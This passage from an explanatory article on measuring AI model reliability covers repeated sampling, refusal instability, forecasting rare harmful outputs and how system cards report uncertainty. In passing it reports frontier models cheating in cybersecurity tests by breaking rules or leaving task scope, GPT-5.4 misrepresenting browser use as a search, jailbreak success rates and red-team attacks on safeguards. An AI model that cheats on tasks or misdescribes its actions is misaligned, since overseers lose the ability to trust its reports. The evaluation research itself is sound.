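| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of models can depend on k, the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples.

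The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B in the right-hand column is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. For some of those requests, only one of the 10,000 answers may have been harmful. Like pass@k, worst-of-k rises towards 100% as k grows.

Errors by the judge have the same effect. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of perfectly safe prompts would show at least one "failure" in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. When k is this large, it is worth having people read the flagged answers.

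A sensible number of samples per prompt (k) depends on how often the model will receive the same request. People seeking harmful output can retry after a refusal, so k = 1 is usually too low for assessing misuse.

Even a precise estimate of how often one prompt produces a harmful answer may not hold when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in seven million for the original wording to about one in 700 for the riskiest rewording.

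### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, revised October 2026) measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 876 prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. It answered each prompt 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random choice of tokens). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

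The *flip rate* is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once. It was between 18% and 28%.

| Model | Flip rate over all 20 configurations | Over 5 samples at temperature 0 | Over 5 samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The flip rate over all configurations mixes chance with the effect of changing the temperature, so it overstates the rate a user would see at one setting. It also comes from 20 samples instead of five, which gives each prompt more opportunities to flip.

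Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as full compliance instead lowered the rate to 17.8%.

When verdicts flip in both directions between runs, a safety benchmark's total can stay almost unchanged, as happens in capability tests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped across four to eight runs per model with greedy decoding. The flips nearly cancelled out, but the study's main measure of harm still moved by up to 0.06 between runs.

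#### Agreement with a majority can hide failures

Larsen also measured how often one sample gives the same label as the majority of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the two matched 92.5% of the time. At a fixed temperature, one sample matched the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the sample is itself one of the votes counted.

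Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth" and recommends at least three samples per prompt, with voting for high-stakes decisions. Voting makes sense for finding a model's typical behaviour, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time and otherwise refuses. The prompt will look safe 70% of the time with one sample, 78% of the time with a vote over three samples, and nearly always with a vote over many. Testers can avoid this by recording the number of failures instead of voting.

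Stable behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Larsen suggests low temperatures for safety-critical applications because labels changed least there, but full compliance was least common (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that some answers at that setting were too incoherent to help anyone. In Broadwater's tests, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of the other three models changed little.

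#### Judges and definitions of failure

Some of the instability comes from the judge. Larsen's two judges agreed on the labels for 89.1% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because both labelled most answers as refusals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Larsen calls this substantial, but it is only moderate for this purpose because the judges agreed least on the answers that matter most. The Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417 of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as full compliance.

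A judge can also give identical answers different labels. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels on nine of them. So at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, identical answers got mixed labels on only one of 643 prompts.

Copyright requests account for much of the instability. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material. On 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A model that sometimes quotes song lyrics and sometimes declines is less worrying than one that occasionally explains how to hurt someone, because the boundary of the copyright rule is unclear.

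The exact size of this concentration is uncertain. If no prompt belongs to two categories, the figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply at least 132 unstable prompts, but Larsen's highest total for any model is about 125.

The definition of failure can affect a comparison even more than the number of samples does. Broadwater took 9,000 samples each from Google's small Gemma 3N model and GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 0, and counted failures in three ways.

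| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater converts these rates into incidents per 100,000 uses, such as 5,361 harmful answers for Gemma 3N. These figures apply only to users whose prompts all resemble the 90 in the test. Most users send ordinary requests, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower.

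### Measurements on newer models

Larsen's models are small, and comparable flip rates for refusals by 2026 frontier models are hard to find. Recent tests of frontier models more often report rates per run. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published how often five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text. The institute counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by leaving the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

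The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the standard error for GPT-5.4 would be 1.6 points. The three OpenAI models would then be too close to rank, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three times its standard error. If the runs included repeated attempts at the same tasks, there would be more uncertainty about how often the models cheat on similar tasks.

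These results show that larger models also misbehave occasionally, but they don't show whether a model cheats every time on a few tasks or occasionally on many.

Gray Swan's results for models released in November 2026 have the same limitation. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance of a break within one attempt (k = 1) was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The chance over several attempts depends on how the breaks are distributed over the prompts.

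### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Direct testing can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million uses unless the tester can afford about three million trials. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from prompts on which the model fails rarely but measurably. Even when every visible answer is a refusal, some prompts are closer to failure than others, and the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. The method has four steps:

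1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in an evaluation set, for example 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is. The highest of 1,000 stands for one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest for one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to, say, one prompt in 100,000.

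Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻². The exponent has halved as the number of prompts grew tenfold. A straight line through the scores means that the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase. The method therefore predicts 10⁻¹ for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10^(−0.5), or about 32%, for the riskiest in 100,000, even though none of the first 1,000 prompts fails more than about 1% of the time.

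The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

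Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. But real failures can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues took 100 to 500 samples per prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

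For such a forecast to work, several things must hold:

- The prompts in use must come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt and that users may find new applications.
- The evaluation set must be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. With only ten points behind each line, a few unusual prompts can change the forecast.
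- The tester must be able to measure small probabilities. If all samples from all prompts are clean, there is nothing to extrapolate and only the rule of three applies.
- The pattern must continue beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked it up to three orders of magnitude, and real use can involve far more prompts than that.

The method would not work for a failure with a rare, specific trigger, even if the test used the right distribution. If a model behaves perfectly except when a prompt contains a particular phrase, testing it on prompts without that phrase gives no evidence of the failure.

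#### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose a set of harmful answers has a total probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, with each answer 1,000 times as likely in the altered model. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 samples to produce one failure on average.

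The weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk on new prompts, and the forecasts were good. But they split the 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. The test therefore shows that the forecasts extend to new wordings, but doesn't show whether they extend to new requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training an agent so that the method of Jones and colleagues accurately forecasts its worst performance on many tasks from its performance on a few.

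Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompts that cause extremely long output. The method first finds an output length that a fixed share of prompts exceeds, say 10%. It then generates new prompts that also exceed that length and finds the length that 10% of those exceed. After three such steps, the estimated probability of exceeding the last length is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The method needs only the model's replies, and as few as 200 of them.

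Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models this way. They used greedy decoding, so the failure probability comes from which prompt is drawn, not from randomness in the answers. The prompts are strings of tokens assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. A rare-failure rate therefore depends on both the model tested and the set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as failure rates in real use.

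#### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It later counted the same kinds in the new model's real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Sampling one reply per conversation is sensible here because the aim is to estimate an average rate over varied use.

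OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. That is impressive for behaviours that may occur a few times in 100,000 conversations, but many rates barely changed between models. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they beat that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

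Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real systems around the model. More samples from the same simulation would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected for those differences.

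OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. This would still miss failures that arise only when people use a new model's abilities in ways absent from the old conversations.

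## What developers, leaderboards and evaluators report now

To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know how many times the model attempted each question, how the tester combined the results, which settings the model used, and what any error bar covers. Recent publications often include only some of these facts.

### Capability scores in a system card

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, on September 1, 2026. Except where noted, each score in the card's main capability table is the mean of five trials at the default temperature, so it estimates the model's mean score rather than its best run or majority-vote result. The model works at maximum *effort*, a setting that controls how much it reasons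 before answering.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts at each | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 10 or 15 | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific workflows) | 70 | 10 or 12 | Standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points |
| CritPT-Corrected (theoretical physics) | 71 | 16 | None |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | 49 | 4 | None |
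| Chartography (reading charts) | 100 | 5 | 95% interval |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 108 | 5 | None |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,235 | 5 | ±0.92 points, not defined |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 (coding) | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Anthropic's attempt counts are easy to interpret, but its error figures are not, because it doesn't give the formulas. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard errors seem to result from the pooling error. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 55.8% of 990 attempts, and using 990 as the sample size gives a standard error of √(0.558 × 0.442/990), or 1.6 points. The same formula gives 1.6 for two older Claude models and 1.9 for Mythos 5.1, which made 660 attempts. These values match the published range.

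The 66 tasks include computational biology, formal proofs and computer-aided design, so they are unlikely to be equally hard for the model. If half the variance in the marks came from differences between tasks, the standard error of Fable 5.1's score would be 4.5 points as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks, and 1.1 points as an estimate of its performance on these 66.

The standard errors on Terminal-Bench-Science are about twice as large, despite similar numbers of attempts. Anthropic explains that a given model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. This is useful to disclose because it shows that more attempts would add little. One attempt per task would have given Fable 5.1, which scored 52.6%, a standard error of 6.0 points. Ten attempts lowered it only to between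 3.5 and 4.5. But pooling the attempts would have given less than 2 points, so Anthropic seems to have used different formulas for the two benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference in their standard errors.

A ± is ambiguous when a report doesn't say what it measures. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, for example, Fable 5.1 met every marking criterion on 19.09% of the problems, with the uncertainty given as "± 0.92, n=5". The 0.92 could be the standard deviation between the five runs, which would make the standard error of the mean 0.41. It could also be half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which would make the standard error 0.47, or it could be the standard error itself. All three are arithmetically possible for this score.

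The effort setting can affect a score as much as the number of attempts. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks, Anthropic reports 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort, the setting where it scored highest, and 64.9% for the older Fable 5 at a higher setting. Choosing the best of five settings after seeing the results tends to overstate a model's ability. If all five were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest would be 1.2 points too high on average. But much of the difference between Fable 5.1's settings is probably real, because Anthropic found that the model made more unrequested edits at higher effort, which the grader counts as failures.

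Readers also depend on the developer to label the setting correctly. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench from maximum to high.

### Safety scores in the same card

One safety test in the September card measures how often a model responds harmlessly to clearly harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time (± 0.73) and Claude Opus 5 96.34% (± 0.16). Every model in the table has a ±, unlike most models in the capability tables. But the table doesn't define the ± or give the number of prompts or of samples per prompt.

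The missing numbers would help explain why the ± for Fable 5.1 is more than four times as wide as for Opus 5. If the ± figures are ordinary standard errors, they imply about 950 independent responses from Fable 5.1 and 13,800 from Opus 5. If they are half-widths of 95% intervals, they imply about 3,600 and 53,000. The drop of 1.67 points is 2.2 standard errors under the first interpretation and 4.4 under the second, so it is probably real either way. Anthropic traces most of the drop to requests about illegal drugs. This breakdown by topic is more useful than a narrower error bar because it shows the developer where to look for a fix.

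The companion test measures how often models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1's refusal rate without a system prompt appears as 0%, with no ± value. By the rule of three, zero refusals in 950 independent responses would still allow a true rate of up to about 0.3%, while zero in 13,800 would lower that limit to about 0.02%.

Anthropic tested whether a Claude model helps with covert influence campaigns by writing 16 scenarios and generating ten multi-turn conversations from each, with another Claude model playing the user. The simulated user's messages also vary between conversations, so the ten results reflect both those differences and chance in the tested model. The 160 conversations are equivalent to between 16 and 160 independent trials, depending on how strongly the scenario determines the outcome.

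Anthropic describes two other safety tests more fully. In an automated behaviour audit, two investigator models each explored every starting scenario once, about 4,150 investigations per tested model in all. Anthropic reports the results with 95% bootstrap intervals. In a test of the safeguards against cyberattacks, an attacking model can make up to 400 calls to the defended one. Anthropic standardised this test at eight runs per model to narrow the error bars.

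An error bar is most useful when the reader knows which result would change a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what score on the biological tests would have led Anthropic to assign the model a higher risk level. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the company can judge whether the measurements were precise enough.

### Leaderboards and outside testers

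Independent testers have to divide a budget among many models and benchmarks. In autumn 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 questions of AIME25, a mathematics competition, ten times each, but ran the roughly 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro once. This was a sensible way to reduce sampling noise. If a model has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error from sampling on AIME25 is 8.9 percentage points with one run and 2.8 with ten, compared with 0.4 for one run of MMLU-Pro. The extra runs don't reduce question noise, though, which could be as high as 8.9 points with only 30 questions.

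Some of the company's newer tests don't use percentages. GDPval-AA v2 covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A judge compares two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and the results become Elo ratings, as used in chess. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 holds the first two places, with a rating of 1853 at maximum effort and 1835 at the setting below. Opus 5 has 1824. Anthropic treats the 18-point gap between the two Fable settings as a tie because it falls within the confidence interval. The gap between the lower Fable setting and Opus 5 is only 11 points, so their order is also uncertain. Under the usual Elo formula, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons.

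Proximal, the company behind the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, publishes more about how results vary. It gave each model five trials on each of 34 very long tasks, with scores from 0 to 1. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57, and Fable 5 averaged 0.48. Proximal also reports that Fable 5.1 failed outright in 5% of trials and scored above 0.8 in 38%. Unlike a mean, these shares show how often to expect very poor or very good work. They still need error bars, because with about 170 trials per model, the difference between Fable 5.1's 5% failure rate and Opus 5's 6% is only about two trials.

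Anthropic's card reports CursorBench scores of 73.4% for Fable 5.1, 70.5% for Fable 5 and 70.0% for Opus 5. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured these scores itself. The card doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts, so a reader can't tell whether Fable 5.1's lead of about three points is larger than chance alone would produce.

Outside safety testers often report their effort rather than a failure rate. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests, and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. Those numbers can't be combined into a failure rate because a skilled attacker adapts each request to the last reply.

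Gray Swan reports average cheating rates per run on its public tracker, but when it tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, it counted the questions on which its automated attacker succeeded. The attacker tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. If the harmful questions were a random sample, the attacker might still succeed on up to 3% of other such questions. The result also depends on how many tries the attacker had at each question, which the card's summary of the test doesn't give.

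### A survey of 13 benchmarks

Benchmark makers usually publish less about uncertainty than Anthropic does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveys 13 benchmarks to see which sources of variation their official results include, and its main comparison covers six of the 13.

| Benchmark | Choice of questions | Prompt wording | Temperature | Choice of judge |
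|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| SWE-bench | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| ARC-AGI | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| AILuminate | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| AlpacaEval | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |

AILuminate, a safety benchmark, gets partial credit because it uses several model judges. None of the 13 measures how much of the variation comes from prompt wording or temperature, or from interactions such as one judge being unusually strict about particular answers.

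The comparison has no column for repeating the same prompt at the same settings, so it doesn't show how many benchmarks publish repeated runs. It also covers only what benchmark makers do, and developers can add their own repeats, as Anthropic does on several versions of SWE-bench.

To find out which omissions matter most, Messing had three model judges classify 141 recorded replies as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every reply eight times for each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures. Disagreement between judges over particular replies accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. Using three judges and three wordings, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single classification. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%.

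The eight repeats asked a judge about the same recorded reply again. They show that these judges were fairly consistent with themselves, but they don't measure whether the tested model would have given a different reply the next time. The result therefore doesn't show that safety tests can do without repeated samples.

### How true numbers can mislead

A table can rank models wrongly even if every score in it is correct. Suppose four companies sell model B under different names, and the model has a 0.6 chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly. Each company samples five answers per question. The first reports the mean score, which is 60%. The second reports its best run, which averages 66%. The third takes a majority vote and reports 68%, and the fourth reports pass@5, which is 99%. A table that lists these scores without saying how each was calculated ranks four identical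 models as if they differed.

Such mixtures can arise whenever developers copy their rivals' results. Anthropic states that it generally takes other companies' figures from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. The card labels several of the resulting differences. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Claude models used Anthropic's coding software and GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's. On Chartography, Gemini 3.7 Flash ran at medium effort and the Claude models at maximum.

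Adjacent bars in a chart can also come from different numbers of attempts, which is harder to see. On ArXivMath, Mythos 5.1's 91.33% is 179 correct answers out of 196, or four attempts at each of 49 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 65.99%, which comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 196, but it fits 97 out of 147, or three attempts per problem. This difference has no bearing on the 25-point gap between the two models.

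The marking rule can change a score far more than repeating the test does. On OSWorld 2.0, the same work by Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when every checkpoint had to pass. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the model met 90.81% of the individual criteria but met every criterion on only 19.09% of problems.

Testers must also decide how to score refusals. Fable 5's safeguards make it refuse some benchmark questions, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of outside leaderboards when testers counted these substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Both approaches are defensible, since counting the substitute answers measures the product customers use and excluding them measures the model itself.

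The two treatments can appear in one row. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, Fable 5 scored zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened, while another Claude model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 overall, compared with 17.1 for Fable 5. Some of that gain may come from the different treatment, but readers can't work out how much without knowing how many tasks were affected.

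Publishing only the best of several scores can also mislead. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. In a simulation of a similar strategy, choosing the best of ten configurations raised a score by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 27 configurations, the gain would be about 30% larger (Messing says roughly 40%). The simulation treats the configurations as equally good, whereas some of Meta's versions may have been better than others. Most of the simulated gain also came from choosing a lenient judge, which a developer can't do on a leaderboard where the public votes.

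Demonstrations may also be selected from many attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes models that designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One success shows that a model can do something, and a checked proof is valuable however many attempts came before it. But a customer would also need the number of failures to judge whether the next attempt is likely to succeed.

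### Fuller disclosure

The technical report on *Jais 3* comes closer to giving readers everything they need. It reports three runs per benchmark and their standard deviations, and its appendices list the sampling settings, all the benchmarks, and results at low effort, and explain how failed answers were handled. The developers also released the evaluation code, so others can repeat the runs or add more.

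The developers also had three language models audit 15 Arabic benchmark sets, and removed the 5.3% of items that all three judged to be flawed. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although there are now 32. Repeated sampling can't reveal such a mistake, because a model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong every time. The developers published the discarded items, so critics can check whether the removals favoured the developers' own models.

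Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much a model's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the value calculated from three runs of one model, at 95% confidence. Averaging over several models makes the estimate steadier. On the 100-question benchmark where the average standard deviation was 3.1 points, the mean of three runs has a standard error of 1.8 points. A gap of less than about five points between two models' three-run means on that benchmark could easily be due to sampling alone.

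A paired comparison also requires the marks on individual questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, looked at research on compressing models to make them cheaper to run, where the main question is whether the compressed version is less accurate. They found most publications give only the accuracy figures. Yet the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, already saves a mark for every question.

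Their test uses only the questions on which the two versions get different marks. If compression did no harm, the original should be right on about half of these. Suppose the versions differ on 100 of 1,000 questions, with the original right on 62 and the compressed version on 38. The compressed version then scores 2.4 points lower. If both scores are near 60%, an unpaired comparison gives this difference a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could be due to chance. But a fair coin tossed 100 times has only a 1% chance of landing heads 62 or more times, so the paired result is good evidence that the model got worse.

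In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B this way. The probability that chance alone would produce so large an imbalance was about 0.00002. A table of rounded averages would have made the two versions look almost the same. Developers can publish the individual marks without further testing, although they may have to withhold the questions to keep them out of training data.

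### Reasons for running once

Evaluators most often run a model only once because of cost, especially with agents. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one FrontierSWE task, so five trials on each of 34 tasks can take up to about 3,400 hours of agent time per model. A university group may not be able to afford that.

Benchmarks with long tasks are usually small, so their single-run scores are the noisiest. If FrontierSWE marked its tasks pass or fail, the score of a model with a 0.6 chance of passing each task would have a standard error of 8.4 points after one run and 3.8 after five. New tasks would help more, but somebody has to write and check each one, while repeating a task needs only computing time. Proximal's five trials show that a company with enough money can repeat even very long tasks.

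Testers can sometimes save money by lowering a model's effort setting. On GDPval-AA v2, Fable 5.1 scored about as well at the second-highest effort as at the highest while using about 25% fewer output tokens. If output tokens make up most of the cost, four attempts at the lower setting would cost about as much as three at the highest.

Cost is a weak reason to ask short questions only once, since Messing's 50,760 safety classifications cost about $12 in total. A better reason, when the set of questions is large, is that spending the money elsewhere improves precision more. When Messing compared ways to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, asking each question three times meant that two thirds of the calls went to repeats, which added almost no precision. Adding new questions helped most, and once there were no more to add, varying the prompt wording helped most.

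For its test on BenchCAD, which asks models to write programs that reproduce mechanical parts, Anthropic drew 1,000 of the 17,900 available items at random and ran each five times. Running 5,000 different items once would take the same number of attempts and estimate the score on the full set at least as precisely. The repeats would be useful only if Anthropic wanted to know how consistently the model handles each part, and for that it would have to publish more than the average.

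## Choosing the number of samples and reporting the result

The right number of samples per question depends on what the tester wants to find out. A tester estimating a model's mean score on a type of question is better off spending most of the budget on different questions, while one comparing two versions of the same model gains more from extra samples. Scores such as pass@5 and pass^5 need at least five samples per question.

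Certifying that a model is consistent takes far more samples, all on the same task. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its agent handles a certain refund request correctly at least 95% of the time. The agent has to succeed 59 times in a row, because an agent with a 95% success rate would do that just under 5% of the time. If it fails once, the company needs 93 attempts in total with no other failures, and either result applies only to that request.

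For a rare failure, the rule of three gives the number of clean trials needed.

### The best number of samples per question

For a mean score on similar questions, the best number of samples follows from the two variances and two prices. With Q as the between-question variance and S as the within-question variance, Zhou and colleagues give the rule

best K = √( (S × cost of a question) / (Q × cost of a sample) ).

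The rule comes from two-stage sampling, which survey statisticians use when they choose schools and then pupils within each school. Let a question cost a and a sample cost b. A test with N questions and K samples on each costs N(a + Kb), so a fixed budget B pays for B/(a + Kb) questions. Putting that number into the variance formula, (Q + S/K)/N, gives

(Qa + Sb + QbK + Sa/K) / B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. QbK grows with K and Sa/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rule K² = Sa/(Qb).

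For example, a model might have a mean score of 64%, a between-question variance of 0.15 and a within-question variance of 0.08. If writing and checking a question costs 50 times as much as drawing a sample, the best number of samples per question, K, is √(0.08 × 50/0.15), or about five. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 11,000 samples would buy.

| Samples per question | Questions | Standard error for similar questions |
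|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 212 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 183 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 157 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 110 | 3.7 points |

Anything from two to ten samples gives nearly the same precision, so a tester needs only a rough idea of the costs. Zhou and colleagues found the same on their programming problems, where five samples were best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a sample. Staying with five samples would widen the interval by only 1.3% if the true ratio were ten times higher, and by 9% if it were ten times lower.

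On the same data, the formula gives more than one sample per problem once a problem uses as much of the budget as about 3.5 samples. But the number of samples must be whole, so taking a second sample on every problem is worthwhile only when a problem uses more of the budget than about seven samples.

When a large benchmark already exists, asking a new question takes no more work than repeating an old one, so the tester should ask every question once before repeating any. This doesn't apply if the tester cares only about a fixed set of questions.

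The rule also works for comparing two versions of a model, but with different variances. Suppose both versions have the variances above, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. The question part of the variance falls to 0.03, the sampling part is 0.16, and each round of sampling takes two samples, one from each version. The best number is then about 12 samples per question from each version.

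A tester needs at least rough values of Q and S to use any of this. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. In their data, such a pilot on half the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Using all five runs lowered the error only to 0.08, because most of the error came from the choice of problems.

### How large a difference a test can detect

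*Power analysis* means working out, before running a test, whether it is big enough to detect a difference that matters. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does.

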